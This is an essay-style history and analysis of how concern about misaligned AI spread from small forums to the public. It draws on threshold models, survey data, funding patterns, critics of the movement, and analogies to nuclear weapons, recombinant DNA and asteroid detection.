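Machine-learning researchers had the least excuse by about 2015. Their typical answers to AI Impacts' 2016 survey implied that the danger was real, though probably decades away. Ord's argument would have justified putting off some of the research for a danger that far off, but not discouraging the students who wanted to build the field.

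## What does the episode show about how concern about existential risk spreads?

Concern about misaligned AI stayed for decades among a few people who mostly knew one another, then reached the general public within a few months in 2023. Four explanations each fit part of that history. The concern may spread mainly through personal contact in small forums. People may hold it privately and voice it only when enough others have. People who were not persuaded by arguments may become concerned when they see AI systems work. And people may accept that AGI is possible and powerful more readily than that it is hard to align, in which case warnings help lead some of them to try to build it. Some critics of the AI industry think that ideology, money and organised recruitment explain more of the spread than any of these.

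### A few people and small forums

Concern spread through contacts that are easy to trace. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians' list in 1998, Shane Legg heard Yudkowsky give a talk in 2000, and Holden Karnofsky began meeting Carl Shulman and others in 2007. Printed warnings reached far more people but led to less. Norbert Wiener published his in *Science* in 1960, and no organisation came of it. A reader who took Wiener seriously probably had no colleague who did, whereas subscribers to a mailing list could answer each other the same day and look for a donor together.

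This evidence is weaker than it looks. Tracing who influenced the people who became worried will produce a short list of names, but so would tracing how people took up a diet or a chess opening. People who had the same contacts and stayed calm are more informative, because they show that contact exposed people to the argument without making them agree. Robin Hanson debated with Yudkowsky on the Extropians' list, and Ben Goertzel worked with the institute, but neither accepted that an AGI without a provably safe design would very probably be a disaster.

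Small forums also spread mistakes. In 1999 and 2000, Yudkowsky used the same mailing lists to promote a plan to hasten superintelligence, and he later decided that the plan would have killed everyone.

Members of a small group may also mistake repetition for confirmation. In *What I learned from the criticism contest*, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum who had been bothered by an "apparent information cascade in AI risk circles" praised an essay for questioning whether AI developers are really in a race. In an information cascade, people adopt a belief because others hold it, and other people then count them as additional evidence for it. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and five people each judge such claims correctly 60% of the time. If all five independently reach the same verdict, the chance that they are right is 88%. If four of them copied the first, the chance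 is still 60%, but an outsider sees five people agreeing in both cases.

Outside reviewers can catch this, but much of the field developed without them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, and suggests that they lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

### Waiting for others to speak

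Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed how something can go unsaid in a group even when most members would be willing to say it. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person will. His main example was a riot, but he meant the model to cover any yes-or-no decision whose drawbacks depend on how many others make the same choice, such as joining a strike.

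Suppose 100 researchers are all worried about AI, but each has a threshold, the number of others who must speak before they will. The first researcher's threshold is 0, the second's is 1, the third's is 2, and so on up to 99. The first speaks, so the second does too. Those two are enough for the third, and eventually all 100 speak.

If a single threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first researcher still speaks, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the process stops with one speaker. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

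In general, let *r*(*t*) be the share of the group speaking at time *t*, and let *F*(*x*) be the share whose thresholds are *x* or lower. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. In the second group, 1% are speaking after the first step, and exactly 1% have thresholds of 1% or lower, so nothing changes.

Granovetter imagined that newspapers reporting the two outcomes as riots would describe the first group as a crowd of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, although the groups are almost identical. He concluded that "it is hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". Karnofsky made that inference in 2012, when he took AI researchers' silence as a sign that they had an answer to the institute.

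Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give a more extreme case, in which all 100 people have a threshold of 1. They are all eager to act, but none of them does, because each needs one other person to act first.

The model implies that many people can privately hold doubts that almost nobody expresses, and that a small event can lead many of them to speak up at once. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used similar reasoning to explain why revolutions surprise people. People who dislike their government hide their discontent while the opposition looks weak, so a slight growth in the opposition's apparent size can bring down a government that seemed secure. Afterwards the revolution looks inevitable, because the hidden discontent is now visible.

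Some of what happened in machine learning fits this well. In AI Impacts' surveys, the median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% in both 2016 and 2023. Between those surveys, extinction went from a subject that David Krueger called taboo to the subject of a statement signed by the heads of the leading companies. If researchers had spoken up only because they had become more worried, the median should have risen. The form of the statement may also have helped, because organisers of an open letter can collect signatures privately and publish them together, so that nobody has to speak out before the others.

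But thresholds can't explain the silence of people who weren't worried, such as most of the colleagues Krueger met in 2013, or Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio before they changed their minds.

It is also difficult to use the model to explain a silence that lasted for decades. Macy and Evtushenko point out that Granovetter's original article did not test the model on real groups, and that his imaginary people never act out of character. They ran simulations in which people usually followed their thresholds but occasionally spoke too early or stayed quiet too long. With an average error rate of about 3%, most of the sensitivity to a single threshold disappeared. In the example above, if anybody else in the second group speaks out of turn, there are two speakers, which is enough for both people with a threshold of 2, and the rest follow.

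In a field with thousands of members, somebody will eventually speak up by chance. Several people did, but I. J. Good's warning appeared in an environmental journal in 1970, and Marvin Minsky's appeared in a science-fiction book fourteen years later. A researcher willing to speak up once two others had may not have known about the first two. Granovetter allowed for this, noting that the outcome can depend on who sees whom.

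People on the other side of the argument may also be holding back. The power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications, according to the introduction to a collection of critical papers, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Someone whose salary comes from an AI safety grant may likewise hesitate to call the danger exaggerated. Neither side can show that it has a silent majority without asking people anonymously.

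### Seeing machines work

For Hinton, Bengio and Nicholas Carlini, working language models did what arguments had not.

But Karnofsky and Legg began to worry before large language models existed. Impressive machines had also appeared before without causing much alarm. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the best players of the board game Go in 2016. Each excelled at one game, whereas ChatGPT could attempt almost any task that can be put into words, and anybody could try it.

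After ChatGPT came out, the typical researcher seems to have concluded that AGI would come sooner, but not that it would be more dangerous. AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2022, before the release, and again in 2023. Their typical forecast for when machines would outdo people at every task became about 13 years earlier, while their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%. A median can hide movement in both directions, and many people probably pick 5% because it is a round number. The pattern is still plausible, because a chatbot that answers politely is much better evidence that AGI is near than that its goals will be wrong.

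### Do warnings create builders?

Besides claiming that the institute's plan drew DeepMind and OpenAI into a race, Wei Dai says in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that the plan made it very difficult for people who wanted a pause to attract attention and resources. This is plausible, since an organisation that intends to build a superintelligence is badly placed to argue that nobody should build one.

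Steven Byrnes, the plan's main defender, distinguished building a Friendly AI from publicising superintelligence in his reply. He described the reply as about 75% his honest opinion and 25% devil's advocacy. Dai's evidence about DeepMind consists of a talk and an introduction to an investor, which concern only the publicity. Byrnes thinks the 2000 talk hardly even counts as a warning, because Yudkowsky did not yet believe in the danger.

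Byrnes has mixed feelings about the publicity, since it also helped create the field of alignment. He leans towards supporting it on principle, because he thinks one should normally tell people when their lives are at risk. He also points out that Dai himself asked for more publicity in 2004.

The distinction fits DeepMind well, whose founders probably did not see the institute as a competitor, but it is less clear for OpenAI. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI and, in his opinion, had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also says that the "doomer" canon inspired Altman to found the company. Altman may have been teasing Yudkowsky, and neither remark distinguishes the institute's plan from its warnings. His 2015 email to Elon Musk is better evidence of his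 reasons, and the competitor he wanted to beat was Google.

At least as many people will believe the exciting half of the message, that AGI is possible, as will believe that AGI will be hard to align, because anyone who believes the second must already believe the first. Suppose that 1,000 people hear a warning, 200 of them conclude that AGI is possible and powerful, and 50 of those also conclude that it is hard to align. If 4% of the other 150 try to build AGI and a fifth of the 50 work on alignment, the warning has produced six builders and ten alignment researchers. Those totals don't settle whether the warning did any good, because one builder with a billion dollars may matter more than all ten researchers.

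But the founders of the leading companies were not among the 150. Legg, Altman and Dario Amodei had all heard both halves of the message, and went ahead because they wanted somebody careful to build AGI first. A clearer explanation of why alignment is hard might not have stopped them. It would have been more useful to persuade them that a halt was possible, or that they would be no more careful than anyone else.

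### Nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA and asteroids

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, a year after reading H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs. He patented it and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In early 1939, soon after German chemists split the uranium atom, he asked other physicists to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, by which he meant about 10%, but his colleague Isidor Rabi objected that a 10% chance of something that might kill them was not remote.

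A French team published its results anyway. That August, Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, who set up a committee on uranium in October. The American effort grew into the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb. As with AGI, a warning about a dangerous technology led to efforts to build it, because the person giving the warning feared that someone worse would build it first.

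Secrecy about a dangerous technology can also alert rivals to it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Whether the Singularity Institute should have kept quiet about superintelligence therefore depends partly on what rivals would have inferred from its silence.

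Biologists handled recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, very differently. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and others publicly asked researchers to postpone certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows the researchers did. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to agree on precautions, and the main American funder of medical research issued guidelines in 1976.

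Few if any of these scientists feared human extinction, which limits the comparison. They also had several advantages over people worried about AI. Pollack knew whom to call. The field was small, much of its money came from one agency that could impose rules, and companies had little at stake yet. Researchers who paused lost a year or so and could expect to return to the same work.

Concern about asteroids and comets took much longer to spread. In 1694 the astronomer Edmond Halley suggested to the Royal Society that a comet might have caused the biblical flood. He waited about thirty years to publish the idea, apparently for fear of offending the clergy. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues published evidence that an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs. In July 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as wide as the Earth. Four years later,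 NASA adopted a goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across within ten years. The search had no powerful opponents, because hardly anybody profits from asteroids.

| Danger | Early statement | Organised action | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Szilard, 1933 | American uranium committee, 1939 | 6 years |
| Recombinant DNA | Pollack, 1971 | Voluntary pause, 1974 | 3 years |
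| Asteroids and comets | Halley, 1694, or the Alvarez team, 1980 | NASA's survey goal, 1998 | 304 or 18 years |
| Misaligned AI | Butler, 1863, or Good, 1970 | Singularity Institute's alignment research, about 2003 | 140 or 33 years |

The delays are much more alike when measured from the first thing that people could see for themselves. The uranium committee met ten months after the splitting of uranium, NASA set its goal four years after the impacts on Jupiter, and the statement on AI came three years after GPT-3. This supports the view that demonstrations matter more than arguments, although signing a statement is much easier than searching the sky. Recombinant DNA is the exception, since biologists paused their experiments before anyone had shown that they were harmful. They needed less convincing because the pause required them to give up so little.

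### Histories of extinction

In *X-Risk* (2020), the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan explains why people were slow to worry about human extinction. He argues that for most of history people could imagine the world ending in divine judgement, but not a universe that carried on without anyone in it. Many thinkers assumed that everything possible would exist at some time or place. If humanity died out, it or something equally valuable would appear again, so nothing would be lost for good. People could fear extinction only after they had begun to doubt this.

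Émile Torres, in *Human Extinction* (2023), likewise thinks religious beliefs long kept people from taking the possibility of human extinction seriously. Torres divides the time since the mid-nineteenth century by the causes of extinction that scientists knew about. In the 1850s, physicists realised that the Earth would eventually become uninhabitable. After 1945, nuclear weapons made it conceivable that humans could cause their own extinction. The Alvarez team's discovery drew attention to sudden natural disasters in the 1980s, and from about 2000 the greatest fears concerned technologies that did not exist yet.

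Moynihan's argument fits the early history of AI well. Hans Moravec and the young Yudkowsky were not alarmed by superhuman machines, because each assumed that whatever was valuable would survive. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis contradicts that assumption, and Yudkowsky began to worry about machines' goals as he gave it up. The argument explains how a few writers changed their minds, but it explains little about machine-learning researchers, most of whom had no theory about the fate of value in the universe.

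### Ideology, money and recruitment

Torres is also one of the concern's sharpest critics. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces a paper that Torres wrote with Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI and founded the research institute DAIR. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that people should give great weight to the distant future). Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI come from the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. In their view, people building AGI use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability while they concentrate power and harm marginalised groups.

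Gebru and Torres are right that these movements overlap. The same people moved from the Extropians' mailing list to the Singularity Institute, and effective altruists later funded much of the work. The interest in selecting embryos for intelligence also gives the comparison with eugenics some basis, though advocates of embryo selection wanted parents, not the state, to choose.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan doubts that the label is informative. One reason to agree is that it covers both people who want to build AGI as fast as possible and people who want an international ban. Torres replies, in effect, that effective altruists and those who want to accelerate AI have nearly the same vision of the future. They may, but a shared vision can't explain why one group wants to stop, or why Wiener, who belonged to none of these movements, was concerned.

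In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues describe the people worried about existential risk from AI as an "epistemic community", meaning that they share both values and ways of producing knowledge. The community sustains itself through online forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers, and prize competitions. The paper's example is an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and chooses a job at an AI company because of what people on the forums say about doing good. Large sums helped the community grow. In 2022 the Future Fund, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for many organisations and projects that spread these ideas, until FTX went bankrupt.

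Funders describe their own work in similar terms. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has a team that brings people and organisations into the field. According to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, the team has 11 staff and gave away over $150 million in 2025. The post's author joined the team from funding technical research after judging that recruitment did several times as much good, perhaps ten times.

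Money explains the field's recent growth better than its beginning. Karnofsky became convinced while the field was still tiny, and released large sums as a result. Research has not simply followed grants, either. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which compares funding with publications, finds that interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. That figure probably exaggerates the mismatch, because AI companies pay for much of the research themselves. Work on governance had funding before it had publications. The same study finds that governments overtook philanthropists as funders around 2023, so a theory based on a few rich donors now fits the field less well than it did.

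### How could one tell that good arguments did the work?

The practices that Ahmed and colleagues describe would help to spread a true belief or a false one, so it takes other evidence to tell whether the belief is true. A student might join a reading group to meet people and hear a sound argument there. Climate scientists also have conferences, grants and prizes, and this is no reason to doubt that the planet is warming.

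Wiener, Good and Minsky each reached parts of the concern about misaligned AI decades before effective altruism existed. That counts heavily against the idea that the argument originated with donors or an ideology, though donors may still be the reason so many people have heard it. The three did not reach the concern completely independently, since Good had worked with Turing, and Minsky was writing about a story by Vernor Vinge.

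People who worry because of the evidence should worry less when the evidence becomes more reassuring. David Dalrymple and *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, for example, have both at least halved their estimates of the danger. We would learn more from knowing how many people whose jobs depend on the danger have done the same.

The most direct test is to have people with opposing views examine each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a 2022 tournament, where specialists spent months debating with "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events a year or so ahead. The debate hardly brought the two groups closer together. At the end, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

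More of the superforecasters should have come round if the argument were as compelling as its strongest supporters think, and more of the specialists should have given it up if it were plainly bad. The superforecasters did turn out to be worse than the specialists at predicting how fast AI would improve. They gave about a 2% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the specialists gave about 9%. AI systems from two companies reached it in July 2025.
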